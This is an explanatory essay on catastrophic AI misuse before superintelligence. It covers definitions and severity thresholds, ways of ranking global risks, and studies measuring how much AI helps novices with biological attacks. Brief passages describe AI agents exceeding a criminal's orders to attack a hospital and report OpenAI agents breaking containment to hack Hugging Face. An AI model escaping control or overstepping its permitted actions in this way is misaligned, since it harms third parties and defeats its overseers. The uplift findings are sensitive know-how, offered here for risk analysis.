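# Catastrophic misuse of AI before superintelligence, compared with other global dangers

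## What counts as catastrophic misuse of AI before superintelligence

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or government to do harm that could kill thousands of people or more, cause damage of the order of $100 billion, or lead to a lasting tyranny. The AI system does not need to have goals of its own. The systems concerned are mostly general-purpose ones, which write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and, as agents, carry out long tasks on a computer with little or no human direction. Discussion has centred on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattacks, with a smaller literature on war and political repression.

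### Misuse, malfunction and systemic harm

The most widely backed classification of AI risks is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as cloning a voice to trick a relative into sending money. A malfunction occurs when a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, such as inventing facts or writing flawed code. Systemic risks, such as falling demand for junior writers, arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, even if every system works as its makers intended.

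Most misuse of AI is far from catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues count fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images as misuse, along with political manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. They have no separate category for war or state repression, though both can involve using AI to cause harm deliberately.

Misuse, unlike ordinary malfunction, becomes more dangerous as models improve. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates harms that come from a model's competence from harms that come from its failures. A model that helps someone build a weapon does harm by doing well what its user asked, so the danger grows as the model improves, whereas a model that fabricates answers becomes less dangerous. Some malfunctions also become more dangerous with ability. Bengio and colleagues include "loss of control" among malfunctions,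 meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable models, whatever its cause. The term therefore covers a biological attack carried out with AI help, which the International AI Safety Report classifies as a misuse risk.

### Where "before superintelligence" ends

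Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, a definition close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's in *Superintelligence* (2014). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less advanced. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The period before superintelligence covers all AI less capable than superintelligence, including AGI.

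The words "virtually all" matter here because AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues put it. A system could outdo every human at finding flaws in software but remain poor at other work. It would be well short of superintelligence and could still be very dangerous in the wrong hands. Developers have begun to define thresholds for systems short of superintelligence. The top tier for loss of control in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes a model "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects", able to work alone for long periods and to evade monitoring. That is close to superintelligence, though "most" is weaker than "virtually all".

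The category stops at superintelligence because, before that point, a person still chooses the harm and the AI helps them carry it out. The AI's uplift is how much better people do at a task with it than with the tools they already had, such as the internet. A catastrophe by misuse requires both a person who intends harm and enough uplift, so defenders can work on either. Police can look for the person, and the developer can build safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect harmful use of its model. Safeguards protect least when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. With superintelligence, these approaches might not be enough, because a system that outthinks everybody might pursue its own aims regardless of what the person who switched it on wanted.

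The line at superintelligence is convenient but imprecise. An owner could use an obedient superintelligence to commit crimes, and AI agents far below that level can do damage nobody asked for. Some well-known misuse scenarios also straddle the line. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a country, group or individual using weapons that AI helped to invent, after AI has compressed decades of research into a few years. Research at that speed may need AI that is nearly or already superintelligent, whereas helping a novice with a threat that experts already understand needs much less capable AI.

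### A ladder of severity

Sources disagree on how much harm counts as "catastrophic". The lowest threshold in the literature comes from California's Senate Bill 53 of September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold, which it calls "severe harm". The company uses the framework to decide when a model needs extra protection.

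Scholars of global risk consider harm on an even larger scale. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković applied the term to events that seriously damage human well-being worldwide. The usual definitions of existential catastrophe, the most severe category, come from a 2013 article by Bostrom and from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord.

| Term | Harm that qualifies | Source |
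|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | SB 53 |
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | OpenAI |
| Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses is enough; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion is too little; between them the term is vague | Bostrom and Ćirković |
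| Catastrophic risk | Widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order | Chin |
| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects | Bostrom; Ord |

Depending on the definition, "catastrophic risk" can refer to 51 casualties or to several million deaths. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that an AI model poses catastrophic risk unless its author states the threshold.

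The thresholds also differ widely in how much financial damage they treat as equivalent to one casualty. The figure is $20 million for California and $1 million for both of Bostrom and Ćirković's reference points. For OpenAI it is $100 million, if the lowest thresholds its wording allows are 2,000 casualties and $200 billion. Nobody proposed these figures as the value of a life, but they affect which events each definition covers. If an AI agent acting without supervision carried out a cyberattack that killed no one but destroyed $50 billion of property, the damage would be fifty times California's threshold, below OpenAI's, and in the range that the 2008 definition leaves vague.

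OpenAI now uses two of these thresholds. Its governance framework, written to meet Californian and European law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and states that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework, it described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

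The Californian definition covers sufficiently large harm only if it comes about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts with no meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. On a plain reading, this seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a hacker steers the model step by step, however much damage the attack does. The hacker is supplying human oversight, and the attack doesn't involve any of the listed weapons.

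Both thresholds also leave out lost freedom. A ruler could use AI to become impossible to remove while killing fewer than 50 people and destroying less than $1 billion of property, so the definition of catastrophic misuse needs to include lasting tyranny separately.

Global catastrophes are defined by their size, and existential catastrophes are the small subset from which humanity can never recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 3 to 6 percent of the people then alive, but humanity recovered. By Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, even a disaster that killed half the world's people would not be existential if the survivors could eventually rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship with no prospect of ending could be existential with far fewer deaths, because Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia, like an unrecoverable collapse, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

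### Four hard cases

A terrorist who consults a chatbot while preparing an attack is misusing AI, because a human deliberately intends the harm. The AI's contribution is the number of deaths that would not have happened without it. If the attack kills 1,000 people and the terrorist would have killed 900 without the chatbot, that number is 100. Both SB 53 and OpenAI's rules make a similar adjustment. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). OpenAI asks whether an outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could have achieved it at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. Both tests are hard to apply, because a chatbot that patiently corrects a user's mistakes may draw only on information in library books and still make the difference between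 failure and success. OpenAI therefore places help comparable to direct contact with an expert in a higher tier than help gathering published facts.

An agent that exceeds its orders is harder to classify. A criminal might tell an agent to extort money from one company, and the agent might go on to disable a hospital the criminal never mentioned. Chin places the sources of risk on a spectrum from humans to AI, and this case falls between the two. Definitions of loss of control differ on whether it qualifies. OpenAI's definition includes autonomous conduct that would be a crime, such as extortion, if a human did it, so the hospital attack could count. It would not count under Bengio and colleagues' definition if someone had a clear way to stop the agent. The most workable answer is to call the whole episode misuse, because a person released the agent to do harm, and to call the hospital attack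 a malfunction as well. Bengio and colleagues allow for such overlap between their categories. An analyst who uses both labels must still count each death only once.

Under the definitions above, AI agents that break containment on their own, without a harmful order, are a malfunction rather than misuse, even if the result resembles a criminal's work. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the episode did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Most of the incidents that developers must report under that law involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophic harm that has already happened; the exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state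 senator who wrote the law, regards the narrowing of his original bill as a mistake.

Misuse is better defined as deliberate harm, whether or not it is legal. A government could use AI to find, track and jail its critics entirely within its own laws, and if misuse meant illegal use, the most powerful potential abusers could exempt themselves by changing the law. SB 53 does exempt the lawful activity of the United States federal government, which is a sensible limit on what one state can regulate but does not make that activity harmless. The officials may sincerely believe that they are keeping order, so "malicious use", the other name Bengio and colleagues give the category, fits them awkwardly, but they do intend the surveillance and the arrests. Such a case becomes catastrophic when the government kills thousands of people or when its repression leaves the population with no means of removing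 its rulers.

In the last case, a government receives a confident AI assessment that an enemy is about to strike, attacks first, and learns that the assessment was wrong. This is mostly a malfunction rather than misuse, because the AI failed and nobody set out to use it for harm. It may also be a systemic risk if many governments rely on such advice. False alarms nearly caused a nuclear war in 1983, and 80,000 Hours suggests that better detection by AI could make them rarer. A war that leaders choose for conquest and fight with AI is misuse, because the harm is deliberate even if the AI's estimate of the odds was also wrong. SB 53 would probably not treat either war as a "catastrophic risk", even if millions died, because bad advice to a commander is not weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or escape from control.

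### The 2023 statement on AI risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for the world to make preventing human extinction from AI "a global priority", along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

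The sentence's brevity made wide agreement possible but left a lot out. It covers only extinction, the most severe outcome, and it neither separates misuse from loss of control nor ranks the three dangers it names. A survey from the same year shows how little can be concluded from general expressions of concern. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers about eleven worrying scenarios. According to 80,000 Hours, 73 percent felt substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share did about authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. The spread of false information scored higher, at 86 percent. This does not necessarily mean that respondents thought false information was deadlier than engineered viruses. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, they may have had likelihood in mind, or severity,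 or both.

The dangers are also hard to rank because they overlap. Pandemics and nuclear war are two ways AI misuse could kill on a global scale, and 80,000 Hours argues that cyberattacks would most likely threaten humanity's survival only by triggering another danger of this kind. To compare the danger from AI with the danger from pandemics, one must first decide how to classify a pandemic that someone started with an AI's help.

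## The criteria by which global dangers are compared

How global dangers rank depends on the criteria used. Analysts consider how likely a danger is, how many people it would kill, how far it would spread and how long the damage would last. They also consider whether it is growing, how soon it might strike, how good the evidence is and how much extra effort would achieve. Each criterion leaves something out, and switching criteria can reverse the order of two dangers.

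### Probability and expected deaths

The probability of a catastrophe means little without a period. If an event has the same probability p every year, and one year's luck has no bearing on the next, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the risk of a catastrophe is p every year, the chance of getting through n years safely is (1 − p)^n. At 1 percent a year, the risk is about 3 percent over three years and 39 percent over fifty. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the same relationship to convert a 17 percent risk over a century into about 1.85 percent per decade. They acknowledge that the risk may not be constant, since the worst years for AI and pandemics could be more than a decade away.

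Probability gives no idea of size, so analysts often combine it with deaths:

expected annual deaths = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …

Each p is the yearly probability of one possible outcome, and each d is the number of deaths that outcome would cause. In a hypothetical example, danger A kills 200,000 people every year, danger B has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 10 million, and danger C has a 0.01 percent chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive.

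| Danger | Chance in any one year | Chance of happening within 50 years | Deaths if it happens | Expected annual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| B | 1% | 39% | 10 million | 100,000 |
| C | 0.01% | 0.5% | 8 billion | 800,000 |

A is more likely than C, but C has four times the expected deaths. C's 800,000 expected deaths a year are an average, and C would not kill that number in any actual year. Over fifty years, by far the most likely result is that A kills 10 million people and C kills nobody, which makes C easy to dismiss on its record. Expected deaths also leave out injuries, lost freedom and the age of the victims, and counting years of life lost would correct only for age.

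### Scope, duration and reversibility

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted dangers by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly each member of the group would fare. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. His endurable examples are a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). A fatal crash is terminal at the personal scope, and a genocide at the local scope. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. Bostrom treated probability as a third dimension, and added that a risk is more serious if people can change its probability.

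The grid separates kinds of disaster but is too coarse to rank them. On a natural reading, a pandemic that killed a billion people, after which the rest recovered, would fall in the same box as the thinning of the ozone layer. Geographic scope is also a poor guide to deaths, since a famine in one large country can kill more people than a worldwide recession. Scope still matters because people elsewhere can send help after a local disaster.

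Duration is how long the harm lasts, and reversibility is whether anyone could undo it. Ord classifies a catastrophe as existential if humanity could never recover from it, so a dark age of ten thousand years that ends in recovery falls in the same category as a bad decade. This test can also obscure indirect effects. A nuclear war that humanity could recover from might still leave the survivors less able to withstand the next disaster, and Ord calls dangers of this sort existential risk factors.

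### Trend, time and evidence

Trend is the rate at which a danger would grow or shrink without any new effort against it. If A's yearly death toll were halving every ten years, it would kill about 2.9 million people over fifty years instead of 10 million. But trends can reverse, and a newly invented technology has hardly any trend to extrapolate.

Global dangers can be compared by the time available to address them. In *The Precipice*, Ord advises giving priority to risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. A sudden risk does its damage quickly, and a sharp one comes without smaller disasters as a warning. He thinks later risks can wait, partly because a richer and more alert world will have more to spend on them, and partly because work done now is more likely to be misdirected. That seems right for most purposes, although some defences take decades to build.

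Ord does not explain how to weigh these tests against each other. In *A critique of The Precipice*, written for a "red team" exercise, four critics imagine two people arguing over which risk to put first. One chooses AI because it is the most probable existential risk and a sharp one. The other chooses nuclear war because it could come sooner and would make other risks worse. The critics found no rule in the book that would settle the argument, and they worry that people will pick whichever criterion supports a conclusion they already hold.

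The quality of evidence ranges from death counts to educated guesses. Humans have never gone extinct, so every estimate for a danger like C rests on indirect evidence and judgement. *A critique of The Precipice* argues that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and its authors disagree about whether unreliable numbers are better than none. They would put more money into resilience, such as emergency supplies of food and medicine, which helps whatever the disaster is.

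Shulman and Thornley answer that a decision often requires only that the risk exceed some low value. For pandemics, they can avoid long-range forecasts. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have come about once a century, and by one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year.

Poor evidence is also no reason to assume a risk is small. Suppose an analyst thinks C's yearly probability is equally likely to be 0.001 percent or 0.1 percent. The average is about 0.05 percent, five times the figure in the table, and C's expected annual deaths rise to about 4 million. Nearly all of those expected deaths come from the possibility that the higher figure is correct, so one good study could change the ranking.

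### How far extra effort would help

Someone with money to spend needs to know what the money would change. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks this down into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Scale is the good done by solving the problem, or a given percentage of it. Solvability, which many writers call tractability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase the resources going to the problem. An extra $10 million doubles the budget of a $10 million field but adds 0.01 percent to that of a $100 billion one. Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money usually achieves less.

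Now suppose that the same sum would cut A by half, B by a tenth or C by a hundredth. It would save 100,000 lives a year if spent on A, 10,000 if spent on B and an expected 8,000 if spent on C. C therefore ranks last by lives saved, although it ranks first by a wide margin on expected deaths. The money would have to cut C by an eighth to save as many lives as it would if spent on A.

Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, because it requires predicting what future work will achieve. Ord mostly avoids the problem with a "principle of proportionality": if risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more so, the world should fund each in proportion to its share of the total risk. If risk is measured by expected deaths, C would get 73 percent of the budget for A, B and C, even though the first sum does far more good against A. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that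 some dangers look more tractable than others from the start. For example, scientists understand biological threats fairly well, but aligning advanced AI is still poorly understood. The critique also traces the principle to an article that offered it only as a conjecture.

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with too little justification. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues for counting the money behind each solution, since a well-funded field may spend most of its budget on things that work badly. Both criticisms matter most when people treat neglect as a reason in itself to work on a problem. A problem may have few people working on it because there is little they could do, and 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others ignore the problem for bad reasons.

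How broadly a problem is defined can also change its score. 80,000 Hours notes that malaria looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of global health, and that an analyst who wanted a particular result could exploit this. By the charity's own scores, work on some problems does 10,000 times as much good as work on others, but it does not believe this gap is real.

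### Future generations

Many philosophers think human extinction would be far worse than the 8 billion deaths that a death count would record. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live for a very long time.

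Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, with lives of a hundred years, there would be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Ord also argues that extinction would be bad because it would destroy what earlier generations built and handed on.

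The argument holds only if the future population is very large, the lives in it are good on the whole, and a world with more good lives is better than one with fewer. It also depends on using expected value, which means multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the results.

In the invented example, cutting C by 1% lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million. C therefore overtakes A if extinction would prevent more than about 92 billion future lives, assuming a life never lived counts as much as a life cut short. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 is far higher. But Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such figures are much too high, even for someone who accepts the ethics behind them.

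One reason is background risk, since people who survive one catastrophe may die out soon afterwards in another. With 10 billion lives per century and a constant 20 percent risk of extinction each century, the expected number of future lives is only about 40 billion, and A still ranks above C. If the risk is 1 percent per century, the number is about a trillion, and C ranks far above A. So the more dangerous the world is in general, the less there is to gain from removing any one danger.

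Falling birth rates support the same conclusion. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. The tiny reduction in risk that Bostrom considers is also larger than it looks, because it applies to the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to be under two in a million per century. Many writers who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

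These corrections can reverse a policy conclusion. In one published model, a $250 billion biosecurity programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved, less than the roughly $100 that the best global health charities spend. Thorstad recalculated the programme's cost with a 20 percent background risk, counting only benefits within the present century, and got $35,000 to $100,000.

The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If that is true, the future is long again and this century matters enormously. The hypothesis is hard to test, and the fall in risk would have to be steep and permanent.

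### Do possible people count?

Some philosophers reject the ethical premise. They hold a view called neutrality, on which people should make existing lives go well, but creating additional happy lives has no value in itself. Extinction would still be terrible for everyone it killed, but the 10^16 would no longer count, and A would again rank first. Thorstad thinks neutrality may remain a sound objection even when the numbers are astronomical, unlike some other objections.

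Neutrality also has two problems. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would live in unrelieved misery, but it is awkward to say that a future person's suffering counts against creating them while their happiness doesn't count in favor. Large policies also change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If certain people would never have existed without the policy that ruined their climate, a view concerned only with making particular people better off has trouble explaining how that policy wronged them. Philosophers have amended neutrality to deal with both cases, but no version has won general agreement.

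Public opinion is also unsettled. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Many people evidently care about the future once they think about it, and care more if they expect it to be good.

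### Distrust of tiny probabilities

Another objection to expected value is that, if there is no limit to how much good an outcome can contain, a big enough prize outweighs any sure gain, however small the chance of winning it. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research that has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favours the research. The principle behind this verdict is "fanaticism", which holds that for any probability above zero and any sure gain, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

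Most people find it absurd to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a modest benefit that is certain, but this preference is hard to reject. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life.

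A person can respond in three ways. They can refuse one of the swaps, which means giving up an arbitrarily larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. They can accept the last ticket. Or they can deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than it began with. Beckstead and Thomas find the first two responses implausible for many kinds of goods, and are not inclined towards the third.

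Some theorists ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. Others put an upper limit on how much value counts. With such a limit, the worth of saving lives today can depend on how close the world already is to the limit, and therefore on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson regards this as deeply irrational and concludes that fanaticism is more plausible.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is less troubled. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he argues that people can put the theory aside when it leads to paradox, as they have done for most of history. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* attributes a middle position to the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which a reasonable person's preferences may be incomplete, and so neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism.

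How much this matters for real dangers depends on how much someone can change the odds. A donor who hopes to shift the odds of extinction by one in a quadrillion is relying on the kind of reasoning that critics distrust, but a government that could reduce them by one in a thousand is not. Regulators routinely put a value on changes of about one in 10,000 in a person's risk of death.

### What present people would pay

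Large spending to prevent catastrophes may be justified without appealing to the interests of future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue this using the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate that a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk of such a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

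Because the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's chance of dying in the catastrophe would be at least five in nine. The programme therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, this benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. It might come only at the end of the decade, so Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans alive today, which is still more than the cost. On assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

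The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world, each consistent with the evidence, and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is a modest claim if the risk is near 1.85 percent per decade, because the programme would remove only about a twentieth of that risk. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the benefits in the $646 billion version of the calculation would no longer cover the cost.

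The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The values that governments put on life imply that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk was justified even with no weight on future generations.

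Shulman and Thornley also think the future-generations argument is too demanding to guide a democracy. A government that took it literally would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would remove it from office. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce the risk almost as much, because the most effective measures against extinction also save many present lives. The two approaches would still rank some dangers differently. Nuclear war, for instance, ranks higher for people who care only about those alive today, because it is much more likely to kill billions than to end humanity.

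The result of a cost-benefit analysis also depends on who pays. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the conservative test for the United States alone, but it would pass for a group of countries that shared the cost.

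## Biological attacks: how much AI helps an attacker

Biological weapons come first on most lists of catastrophic misuse because an epidemic keeps growing after the attacker stops acting. Epidemiologists measure this spread with the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If ten people catch a disease with an R of 2, and nobody is immune or takes precautions, the twentieth round of transmission alone infects about 10 million. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. N initial infections then lead to about N / (1 − R) in total, so 1,000 initial infections with an R of 0.5 lead to a total of about 2,000.

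Unlike pathogens, chemical and radioactive substances don't multiply, so the quantity released caps the number of victims, and wind and dilution usually keep the real number far below that cap. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, yet its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people. A chemical attack could still be catastrophic, since an accidental gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands in 1984, but it is hard to see how a chemical attack could kill millions. The AI developer Anthropic makes the same distinction in its tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, the company's experts explored biological events much worse than COVID-19, but chemical events that started at just over 3,000 casualties.

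The argument covers only contagious diseases. It excludes toxins, which act like chemicals, and anthrax, which killed five people through letters posted in the United States in 2001 but hardly ever passes from person to person. Contagion also deters attackers. They cannot aim an epidemic, and it would probably reach their own supporters, so most governments and armed groups have little use for one. The exceptions are a small number of people who want mass death for its own sake or believe they can protect their own side.

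### Information and laboratory skill

General-purpose language models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, can explain a scientific paper, draft a protocol (the written instructions for an experiment) or suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are narrower models that scientists train on DNA, RNA or protein data and use to predict what a sequence will do or to propose new sequences. A language model can help someone who knows little biology, but a design tool is little use to someone who can't specify what they want or test the result.

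This distinction is weakening because language models working as agents can run specialist software themselves. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, such agents have beaten the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation tasks.

AI models overtook experts on written tests some time ago. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts average 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that includes questions about images, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

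But experts wrote those questions in their own vocabulary, and a beginner may not know what to ask. A beginner who gets a correct answer may still fail to make the experiment work, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. One example is judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. Its main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. It also describes conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate technical instructions. One success is little evidence of how many people tried and failed, and making a bomb is different from making a virus. Still, the example is a good reason not to assume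 that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop everyone.

### Novices at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of AI help with hands-on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

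The participants received only safety training and a short course on using language models. They had goals, such as keeping a batch of cells alive, and had to work out how to achieve them. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in place of a dangerous one.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The 95 percent interval for the ratio of those rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

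The trial's result is imprecise because hardly anyone succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the lower rates it observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a lower chance of success with AI, though they put the probability that AI helped at 85.5 percent. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner.

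The failures did not quite match what the theory of tacit knowledge predicts. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that is supposed to require a mentor, and this was far more than Active Site had expected. The AI group had particular trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are errors of knowledge, and Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology models released since the trial make fewer of them.

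Participants may also have got less from the models than they could have. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants were given an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was also harder in some ways, since they had only eight weeks, had no colleagues to ask and were not allowed to study at home. The models are also well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case for the best models.

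A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory found a difference in the same direction. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The AI users did slightly better, but with ten people that could easily be luck.

### Answers and plans on paper

AI helps beginners much more with work they can do on a computer. In results from February 2026, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology benchmarks as novices without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with scores for experts who used only the internet, the novices with models beat the experts. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

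The gap between 4.16 and 1.42 probably comes partly from the difference between knowing how to do something and doing it, but the two studies also used different people, tasks and measures of success.

Planning an attack takes more than answering questions, but it is still work on paper. Early studies found that AI helped little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

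Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a much larger test of a model not yet released. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers, most of them at Amazon, recruited 527 non-experts to plan an attack with at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, to plan smuggling material. Some used a search engine, some used the model, and some planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had AI help.

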